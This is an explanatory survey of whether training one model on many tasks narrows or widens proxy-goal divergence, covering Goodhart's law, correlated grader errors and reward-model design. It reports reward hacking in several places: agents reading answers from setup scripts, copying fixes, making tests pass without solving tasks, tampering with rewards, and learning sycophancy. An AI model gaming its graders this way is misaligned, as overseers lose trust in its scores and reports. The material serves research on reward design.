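# Whether training on more tasks widens or narrows the gap between proxy and intended goals

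## What the question means and how it can be measured

Developers can seldom train an AI system directly on what they want from it, such as working software, sound mathematics or honest advice, because training requires a number. Instead, they use something countable that usually goes along with what they want, such as the share of tests a piece of code passes or a rater's approval. What the developers want on a task is the *intended goal*, and the countable stand-in is the *proxy*. *Proxy-goal divergence* is the gap between the intended goal and what the system ends up pursuing or scoring well on. Developers now train a single model on dozens of kinds of task, each with its own proxy, and researchers disagree about whether this breadth narrows or widens the divergence.

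### How a score shapes a model

A large language model first learns to predict text. *Fine-tuning* is any later training that adapts it to a particular use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task without an answer to imitate, a *grader* scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, describe typical graders: a program that runs tests on a bug fix, a program that compares a finished spreadsheet with a reference solution, or a second language model that marks the work against a list of criteria.

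*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a common version of the procedure. At each step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. For each answer *j*, the algorithm subtracts the average score of the 16 answers, *r̄*, from that answer's score, *r<sub>j</sub>*, and usually divides the result by the spread of the scores. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 earn the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The designers' intentions affect this training only through the scores.

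The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a scoring rule for factual questions that is meant to produce a model that admits ignorance. On a question that has an answer, a correct reply earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.25. A model that recognises such a question therefore gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.25. Half of the questions have no good answer, and on those "I don't know" earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would average 0.625 by always abstaining and at most 0.5 by always answering. The same rule can therefore reward bluffing or excessive caution, depending on whether the model can tell which questions have answers.

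When no program can check the work, developers often use a *reward model*, which learns from human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. Training against human judgements, directly or through such a model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Every kind of grader has weaknesses. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which describes a system for generating office tasks, acknowledges that programmatic checks can be brittle and that language-model graders can be biased or too permissive. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit the reward model's weaknesses, particularly when the reward model is smaller than the model being trained.

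### An assistant with four graders

Suppose a company trains one assistant on four kinds of work.

| Task | Grader | Intended goal | The grader's own flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Automatic tests | Software that works on every input | The tests cover a few inputs, so a program that merely stores those answers passes |
| Mathematics | An answer key | A sound solution | A faulty argument that lands on the right number earns full marks |
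| Essays | A reward model | An accurate, well-argued text | Longer essays score higher, whatever is in them |
| Support chats | Users' ratings | A customer whose problem is gone | Users mark up agreement and sympathy even when the problem remains |

These are *task-specific errors*, because padding an essay does not raise the assistant's score on coding. But the essay grader and the chat users also have a *shared error*. Both give higher marks to an answer that sounds confident, whether or not it is right, so a habit of sounding sure raises the assistant's scores on half of its tasks.

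### Goodhart's law and the other way to go wrong

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in 2018.

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors, so the top-scoring essay is on average worse than its score.
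- *Extremal*: a link that holds among ordinary outcomes breaks at extreme ones, as when users like thorough replies but a forty-page reply helps nobody.
- *Causal*: where proxy and goal merely occur together, pushing up the proxy leaves the goal where it was, as when a writer adds citations to an essay without doing the research behind them.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with a different aim learns which proxy counts and games it in the service of that aim.

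In each form, the reward is an imperfect guide to the goal. The most visible result is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives everyday examples from current systems, such as writing a program to fit the known test cases and playing down problems in the work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested for reward hacking with four training games, each with a deliberate loophole (one let the model tamper with its reward, another had it evaluate itself). The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

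Divergence can also arise when the reward is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game. The designers wanted an agent to collect a coin and rewarded it for doing so, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Both goals earned identical rewards, so even an accurate score could not favour one over the other. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a wrong goal that fits the training situations but fails in new ones.

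The two faults need different fixes. Moving the coin around would have exposed the runner, while a better coin detector would have changed nothing. In the programming case, more varied problems don't help if every test suite accepts stored answers, but better tests would stop them. Showing that breadth fixes one fault therefore doesn't show that it fixes the other.

### What "more tasks" can mean

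In training, an *environment* is a task together with its setting and scoring rule, though researchers use the term loosely. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the setting from the task. The setting consists of the possible states, the available actions and the probabilities with which actions change states. The task contains the reward function, the starting states, the weight on future rewards and the time limit. The same maze can therefore be used for several tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors, and a task such as grasping a cup can recur under different friction or lighting.

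*Breadth* can therefore mean more tasks, as when the company adds essays to code, or more varied situations within one task. For web search, the K2 Team shuffled the names and descriptions of the search tools and the wording of the prompt so that the model would not fit itself to one interface. They used the same version for all attempts at the same prompt to keep the comparison fair.

Breadth can also mean more kinds of grader, but counting domains may overstate this variety. The K2 Team trained in five domains using deterministic rule-checkers, assertions about the final state of a database, answer matching and file inspection. In all five, however, a language model judged at least part of the work. If these judges all favor confident prose, the five domains provide far fewer than five independent checks.

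A training set can be very broad in one of these ways and narrow in another. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 3,300 environments by first solving a mathematical model and then presenting it as a set of tools for an agent to use. The environments provide many tasks but essentially one kind of grader, because the scoring reference always comes from the solved model.

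Any comparison between narrow and broad training also has to specify whether total compute or compute per task stays constant. Suppose a developer goes from 4 tasks to 40. If total compute stays at *C*, each task's share falls from *C*/4 to *C*/40. If compute per task stays at *c*, the total grows from 4*c* to 40*c*.

Adding environments does dilute training in practice. With 256 prompts a step and 21 environments, *Nemotron 3 Super* would have had about 12 prompts per environment on an even split. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that, for the larger Ultra model, adding environments weakened the learning signal in each domain. NVIDIA responded by training more than ten specialist models and using them to teach the main one. Results from comparisons with fixed total compute do not carry over to comparisons with fixed compute per task, or the reverse. If cheating falls as tasks are added under a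 fixed total, the model may have had less practice against each grader. If compute per task is fixed, the broader model has had more training overall, which may have made it better at everything, including finding loopholes.

### Measuring the divergence

One measure is the gap on each task between the score and the intended result. Another is the share of tasks on which the system cheats. A third is how the system behaves on tasks it never trained on.

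*K2-Horizon* includes an audit that measured both the gap and cheating. The team ran its largest model eight times on each of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed the automatic check. A second model then read each passing attempt in full, next to the reference solution, to decide whether the agent had really solved the task, and flagged 24 as cheating. In some the agent had read the expected answer in a setup script, in others it had copied the fix from a public code repository, and in two it had made the tests pass without solving anything. Counting the 24 as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%, a gap of 3.3 points.

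The cheating rate depends on the denominator. It is 4.8% of passes or 3.4% of attempts, but the flagged cases fell on 10 of the 89 tasks (11%), with five cases from a single task. The auditor was a language model, so its judgment of the intended result is also a proxy, though a more careful one.

The audit is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks because, although the reinforcement learning had included nothing related to this benchmark, a later round of supervised fine-tuning had shown the model demonstrations in the same terminal format. A checkpoint from before that round provides better evidence, and its results were mixed. Reinforcement learning had raised the pass rate on these untrained tasks from 37.8% to 46.1%, while the number of replies that the terminal software rejected as malformed had risen from 1.49 to 3.26 per attempt.

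The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the company first trains the four-task assistant on code and mathematics, then adds essays and chats. The share of coding tasks on which the assistant stores the test answers drops from 8% to 3%. Meanwhile, the essay grader's average mark rises from 60 to 85, but the average from a panel of experts, marking the same essays on the same scale, rises only from 58 to 65. Cheating has declined, while the gap on essays has grown from 2 points to 20. An auditor would not call any of these essays a cheat, because their only fault is that they state claims too confidently. If the assistant is then asked to summarise a contract, which it never practised, it may use the same overconfident tone.

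The essays in this example still improved by 7 points, so the gap can widen while training makes progress on the intended goal. A widening gap differs from *overoptimisation*, in which training continues past the point where the intended result stops improving.

A similar effect appears in the training records of one K2 specialist, trained for office work. The score used to train it rose by 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the score for the work alone rose by 11.0 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%. The rest of the gain in the training score came from avoiding penalties for faults such as badly formed commands. The training score therefore overstated the real improvement by a factor of about two, although the two scores were almost equal by the end.

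### How broad training is now

According to Barber and Denain, the current wave began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems. *Nemotron 3 Super*, from April 2026, used 21 environments and 37 datasets. They covered mathematics with and without a calculating tool, formal proof, programming, science questions, following instructions, long documents, puzzles and the use of software tools. One environment also trained the model to avoid needless refusals, and another to resist attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. Training on everything at once gave steady gains, whereas training on one environment led to severe losses on other benchmarks. These results are evidence about ability, but they don't show how the gap between scores and goals changed.

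By October NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had added financial research in company filings. The K2 Team's five domains were search, tool use, office work, reasoning and instruction following, with 5,600 tasks for office work, 7,500 for reasoning and 15,000 prompts for instruction following. They trained a separate specialist in each domain and then merged the five sets of weights, so the finished model's breadth did not come from a single run that used all the graders at once.

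Other counts are far higher. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 804 environments built from 2,042 software tools in areas such as finance, communication and data storage. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) gathered about 15,000 environments from 146 public code libraries, but warns that many are near-copies and that the count alone is a poor measure of variety. Prices also vary widely. Barber and Denain were told that a commissioned task costs $200 to $2,000, while Shen and colleagues' pipeline makes an environment for a few cents. In Barber and Denain's interviews, buyers' main concern about quality was reward hacking.

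### Two rival answers

The optimistic answer is that training on more tasks narrows the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, holds that agents trained on a single type of environment tend to overfit its reward structure. On this view, a trick that exploits one grader won't work on the next, unrelated grading errors may cancel out, and a wrong goal that fits one task will fail on another. The pessimistic answer is based on what the tasks still have in common, including the presence of a grader and any errors the graders share. *Physics of RL* argues from a simplified mathematical model that more diverse training makes *reward-seeking* more likely. A reward-seeking system chooses its actions by what it believes the grader rewards, and this strategy works on every task.

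## When errors in many reward signals cancel and when they add up

The average of several imperfect measurements is usually more accurate than any one of them, provided their errors are unrelated. The optimistic answer is that training works the same way, so the graders' accidental preferences should even out over many tasks. This argument holds for only some kinds of error, and it depends on the system using the same habits on every task.

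### Shared and task-specific error

Consider a habit that the four-task assistant might acquire, such as checking its work before answering. Let *V* be the habit's true value, meaning how much it helps with what the designers want, and suppose for simplicity that this is the same on every task. On task *i*, the grader gives the habit the score

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *V* + *S* + *T<sub>i</sub>*

where *S* is the shared error, identical on every task, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the task-specific error. Both errors are zero on average across possible habits, and they are unrelated to each other and to *V*. Their variances (the average squared distance from the mean) are *s* for the shared error and *t* for each task-specific one.

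Over *N* tasks, the error in the average score has variance *s* + *t*/*N*. The shared error is the same in every score, so averaging leaves its variance at *s*. The task-specific errors partly offset one another. Their sum has variance *Nt*, and dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², leaving *t*/*N*.

The table shows this calculation for *s* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.8. These values are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

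| Tasks (*N*) | Error variance of the average score | Shared part of that variance | Expected true value per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 71% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 96% | 0.83 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 100% | 0.83 |

The first few tasks account for most of the reduction in variance, but the variance never falls below 0.2, however many are added. By the hundredth task, almost all the remaining error is shared across tasks.

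A flaw can survive averaging even if it affects only some of the tasks. An error that affects a fraction *f* of the tasks contributes *f*²*s* to the variance of the average. The essay grader and the chat users, who account for half of the assistant's tasks, favour a confident tone, so this error contributes 0.05 instead of 0.2. If the company adds ten more tasks and half of the new graders also favour a confident tone, the contribution stays at 0.05. It falls only if fewer than half of them do.

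If the scores are added instead of averaged, the shared part of the total error grows in proportion to *N*, while the task-specific part grows only with the square root of *N*. Their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances) are *N*√*s* and √(*Nt*), which are equal when *N* = *t*/*s*. Here that happens at four tasks, where both are about 1.8. At 100 tasks the shared part is about 45 and the task-specific part about 9. The sum is the better model when a developer holds compute per task constant, because each new task then further reinforces the same habit. The average suits a developer who spreads a fixed amount of compute over more tasks.

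### What training selects

Training favours habits with high scores, so its results depend on how much true value a high score indicates. Suppose true value varies across habits with variance 1 and all the errors are normally distributed. A habit with an average score of *u* then has an expected true value of *u*/(1 + *s* + *t*/*N*), as shown in the last column of the table. With one task, half of a high score is error. As the number of tasks grows, the proportion of true value rises towards a limit of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Training on more tasks therefore weakens the regressional form of Goodhart's law but does not eliminate it.

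Training on more tasks can make the shared flaw more prominent even as it narrows the gap between score and true value. Suppose training settles on a habit whose average score is three standard deviations above the mean. With one task, that score is 4.24, made up on average of 2.12 of true value, 0.42 of shared error and 1.70 of task-specific error. With 100 tasks, the score is 3.30, made up on average of 2.73 of true value, 0.55 of shared error and 0.02 of task-specific error. The gap has shrunk from 2.12 to 0.57, but the shared error has grown from 0.42 to 0.55. An auditor who measured only the shared flaw, here overconfidence, would conclude that adding tasks had made things worse.

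Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) made the favourable half of this argument precise in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They proved that training on the average of *n* reward models approaches the result of training on a perfect one. The bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of reward models halves it. The proof requires bounded scores and reward models that are individually noisy but correct on average, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

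### How much error AI graders share

When several graders mark the same answers, the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, measures how much error they share. If the shared error variance *s* and the independent error variance *t* add up to 1, *ρ* equals *s*, and *N* graders carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which is the reciprocal of the variance formula. This number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.2, a thousand graders carry less information than five independent ones.

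Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation among language models picking the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with downloadable weights, each used with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs with trusted labels, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

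Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91–93% of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). A designer who adds weaker graders for their independence may gain less than the formula suggests, because those graders' individual errors are larger.

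*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, with nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none. Graders can also share errors with the model they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves.

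These correlations show that replacing one language-model judge with another does little to make errors independent. They do not directly give a value of *s* for multi-task training, where each task has its own answers and often its own grader.

### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation for selection assumed normal errors, which are rarely very large. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are a standard example, since crashes and windfalls are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

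In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selecting outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected outcomes grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value instead falls back to that of an outcome chosen at random. This is because the highest scores then come from extreme errors, which are as likely to occur on a poor outcome as on a good one.

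Developers often try to limit the effect of grading errors by penalising a model for drifting from its starting point. They usually measure drift by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the old and new models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. They pick a very high score *h* and raise the probability of outputs scoring above it to *c*/*h*, where *c* is a constant. Because these outputs each score at least *h*, this adds about *c* to the average score. As *h* increases, the altered outputs become so rare that the KL divergence approaches zero. The new model then behaves almost exactly like the old one and is no more useful, but its average score can be made as high as one likes by choosing a larger *c*.

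Averaging over tasks gives weaker protection against heavy-tailed errors. When a sum of such errors is very large, the cause is usually one huge error rather than many moderate ones. Suppose 99 of the assistant's tasks have scores between 0 and 1, while the hundredth is scored by a program's speed in runs per second. A program that tampers with the timer could score a million, outweighing everything the assistant did on the other tasks. Adding tasks can make such exploits count for less, but the average of any fixed number of heavy-tailed errors is still heavy-tailed, so sufficiently hard selection still leads to failure. For the Cauchy distribution, an extreme case with infinite variance, the average of a hundred errors is spread as widely as a single error.

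Capping each score prevents an error from producing a huge reward, and a pass-or-fail test is already capped. But a cap can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. Scores were roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on 30,000 strings of random text and for the larger model on 16,000 passages from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found only small gains, and the chat model would almost never have produced those strings. The evidence favours light tails for these two reward models, though a more powerful search might find larger errors. It doesn't apply to other kinds of graders, such as the program timer.

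Light-tailed errors can still make selection fail if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with variance 1. The grader adds normal noise with variance 4 to middling outcomes, those with true values between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. The error averages zero at every level of true value, yet middling outcomes with large positive noise get the highest scores, and stronger selection still picks them. Training on more tasks can fix this if the noise is independent across tasks. Averaging over five or more tasks brings the noise variance below 1, and the best outcomes again get the highest averages. If the noise is the same on every task, adding tasks does not help.

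El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the usual assumption that error and goal are independent. It finds that when errors are normally distributed, the expected goal can keep rising as selection tightens, even as the correlation between score and goal goes to zero. The top-scoring candidates would then be good, but we could no longer tell from their scores which was best.

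### Systems that can tell their tasks apart

Everything so far treats a habit as something the system has on all its tasks or on none. But a language model can usually tell from the prompt whether it is writing code or helping a customer. The standard form of multi-task reinforcement learning even supplies this information. As *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) sets it out, training maximises the average return over *k* tasks,

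*J*(*θ*) = (1/*k*) Σ *J<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the system's adjustable parameters, and the system receives a label identifying the current task.

A system with enough capacity to behave differently on each task maximises this average by maximising each term separately. The assistant can store test answers when it writes code, pad its essays and flatter its chat users. Flattery does not lower its score on the code tests, because those tests are run only on code. The errors therefore do not cancel, and in the numerical example the expected true value per unit of score stays at 0.5 on every task, whether there is one task or a hundred.

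Adapting to each task is normally an advantage. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving agents explicit information about their surroundings so that they can act optimally in each environment instead of using a compromise that suits the average. But if the graders are flawed, acting optimally includes exploiting each grader's flaw. Averaging across graders may therefore protect least against this exploitation in the most capable models, because they are best at recognising what kind of task they face.

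Real models fall between one fixed habit and a separate habit for every task, because all their tasks use the same weights. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how a trait such as agreeing with the user spreads under these conditions. If an observer can score the trait from the prompt and the answer alone, its average level changes in one training step by

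Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *z*)

where *z* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability. Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, to describe natural selection.

With a fixed mix of prompts, this overall covariance is the average of the covariances on the individual prompts, so a trait can become less common on some tasks and still become more common overall. The average can also hide changes on individual tasks. If flattery becomes ten points more common in chats and ten points less common in an equal number of code reviews, its average level stays the same, but chat users receive more flattery.

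Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. Only correct answers earned a reward, and in different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time. The researchers then measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 questions. When the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options, so for a model that struggled with the arithmetic, following the suggestions earned more reward on average. It lost reward on questions where the suggestion was wrong, but gained more on the others.

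Cheating may be a single habit in some models and many separate habits in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models also used others more often, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. In models like GPT-OSS, penalizing cheating on one task could plausibly reduce it on others, and rewarding it could make it spread. In models like Qwen, each loophole is closer to a separate problem, so adding reliable graders for other tasks would do little about it.

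### Treating each reward as evidence

Averaging is only one way to use several flawed rewards. Another is to treat each reward as evidence about the intended goal and infer the goal from all of them together. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed the method for a single proxy. They assume that a designer tends to write down a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind:

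P(proxy | goal, training environment) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

The number *β* represents the designer's competence. Bayes' rule then yields the probability of each possible goal given the proxy. Goals that would have produced the same behaviour in the training environment remain equally plausible, even if the designer wrote down only one of them.

They tried this in Lavaland, a simulated grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the proxy favored short routes and dirt. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to account for. A robot that followed the proxy literally often drove through the lava. The inferring robot had no evidence about the value of lava, so it considered many possible values and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava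 much less often, even in a version where no sensor was designed to detect lava. The gain was smaller when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for a target.

This caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they model the designer's errors as independent, and they leave systematic errors to later work.

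*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extended the method to several environments. Designers normally adjust one reward until it works everywhere, but a correction for one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues instead asked people to write a separate reward for each environment. They multiplied the probabilities of these rewards under each candidate goal to find the goals that best explained the whole set.

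Two studies compared the approaches, one with 30 people on grid maps and the other with 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants saw the desired path and moved sliders until the robot followed it. Across the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced *regret*, the true reward the robot loses by not behaving optimally, by 69.8% in environments the participants had not seen.

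Further experiments on the grid maps varied the number of environments from three to nine. Separate design consistently gave lower regret, but the time saving was significant only with five environments. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant kinds of terrain. When each contained all five, designing each reward required the same trade-offs as designing a joint one, and the advantage largely disappeared. Because participants were copying a path the researchers had chosen, the study tested how well people translate a clear intention into numbers, not what happens when their idea of the task is mistaken.

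The choice of environments matters as well as their number. Larian, Lin and colleagues proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can be consistent with more than one goal. They obtained lower regret by choosing environments that ruled out different goals.

Multiplying probabilities assumes that, given the true goal, the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. If they are not, the method overstates how certain its conclusions are. With the illustrative numbers, treating 100 errors of variance 1 as independent gives a variance of 0.01 for their average, when the real figure is about 0.21. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between AI systems. In 28% of their samples from one set of questions, counting every judge's vote as independent made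 one system look significantly better, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) examines what to do when two inferred rewards conflict. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake, so a method that relies on her words and one that relies on her choices confidently reach opposite conclusions. Multiplying the probabilities that the two methods assign to each goal gives every goal a very low probability, and the result after rescaling may be meaningless. The paper's alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates agents that follow each reward, mixes their behaviour in varying proportions and infers a reward that would explain each mixture. Following any of these inferred rewards does at least as well on the true goal as following the worse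 of the two original rewards.

Wherever the two original rewards lead to the same behaviour, however, all the inferred rewards lead to it too. This is useful when that behaviour is right. A household robot, for example, doesn't need to ask whether to use soap on the dishes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that it is a problem when both rewards favour the same undesirable behaviour. Their variant of the method mixes the two rewards feature by feature and so accounts for more kinds of mistake, but if both rewards give a feature the same wrong weight, every mixture does too.

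## Reward models that judge many kinds of task

When one reward model scores several kinds of task, a wrong weight on a feature such as length can distort its scores on all of them. Developers still have good reason to want a general model, because most reward models cover narrow domains and often generalise weakly to other tasks, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes. Whether a general model narrows the gap between proxy and intended goals depends on what it learns from each domain and how much of that carries over to the others.

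### From pairwise judgements to a score

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. They then collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

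P(*y*<sub>1</sub> beats *y*<sub>2</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>))</sup>)

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

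A reward model trained on raters' choices also learns their biases. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting model then scores the more confident answer about 0.4 higher, because that difference corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen. Collecting more judgements from the same raters makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

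The formula also leaves part of the score undetermined. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so a score of 7 on an essay and a score of 7 on a program are not comparable. This doesn't matter when training subtracts the average score of the answers to each prompt, but it does when developers combine several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

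A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique and then a verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method as reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct verdict. A careful critique and a careless one therefore earn the same reward if they lead to the same verdict.

### What happens when developers add domains

Judging mathematics means checking each step, judging code means thinking of unusual inputs, and judging safety means working out what the user intends. A general reward model has to do all of this with one set of weights. Su and colleagues write the effect of one training step on the loss (the training error) in domain *e* as approximately

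Δ*L<sub>e</sub>* ≈ −*η* [*λ<sub>e</sub>*‖*g<sub>e</sub>*‖² + Σ<sub>*d*≠*e*</sub> *λ<sub>d</sub>*⟨*g<sub>e</sub>*, *g<sub>d</sub>*⟩]

where *η* is the step size, *λ<sub>d</sub>* is the weight on domain *d*, and *g<sub>d</sub>* is the gradient, the direction in which that domain's loss rises fastest. The product ⟨*g<sub>e</sub>*, *g<sub>d</sub>*⟩ is positive when two domains call for similar changes to the weights, and training on one then helps the other. It is negative when they call for opposing changes. A reward model might, for instance, learn from mathematics to favour complete answers, which is the wrong lesson for a request that deserves a refusal.

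Su and colleagues added domains one at a time to the training of a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
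| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Performance on code improved with every addition to the training, even before the model had trained on any code. Performance on mathematics fell almost four points from its peak, and performance on safety got worse until the training included it. Specialist models, each trained and tested on its own domain, did better overall than the mixed model. On JudgeBench, a harder test of mathematics and code, the specialists averaged 75.4% and the mixed model 69.0%. With a different base model, the averages were 69.7% and 57.8%.

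Much of this loss came from the training method. When Su and colleagues trained the specialists first and then used them to teach a single model word by word, that model reached 73.1% and 69.3% on the same test. The mix of data also mattered. Mathematics made up 63% of the text the model generated in training, code 22% and safety 15%. Without a correction for this imbalance, accuracy fell 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety but barely changed on mathematics.

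Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found that training on many fields helped some reward models. They trained models on questions from 14 fields, including law and health, either all together or one field at a time, and had each model choose the best of 16 solutions. Models that output only a score did much worse when trained on a single field, while those that wrote out their reasoning lost little and improved in some fields.

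The two results are compatible. All 14 fields used the same criterion, a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, so training across them was unlikely to teach the model conflicting standards. It also used far more examples than training on one field. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models that output only a score need a lot of data, so some of the gain may come from the quantity of examples rather than their variety.

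### Training a policy against a general reward model

Accuracy on a test set poorly predicts how a reward model will behave in training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models to judge summaries, and at the largest size their accuracies were close to 71.4%. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. A more informative test is to train a *policy*, the model that writes the answers, against the reward model and measure the results independently.

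In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 prompts, using a general reward model trained on human preferences. They varied the prompts and compared the reward model with a program that checks final answers. MATH500 consists of mathematics problems, HumanEval consists of programming problems, and AlpacaEval 2 compares open-ended answers.

| Training prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
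|---|---|---|---|---|
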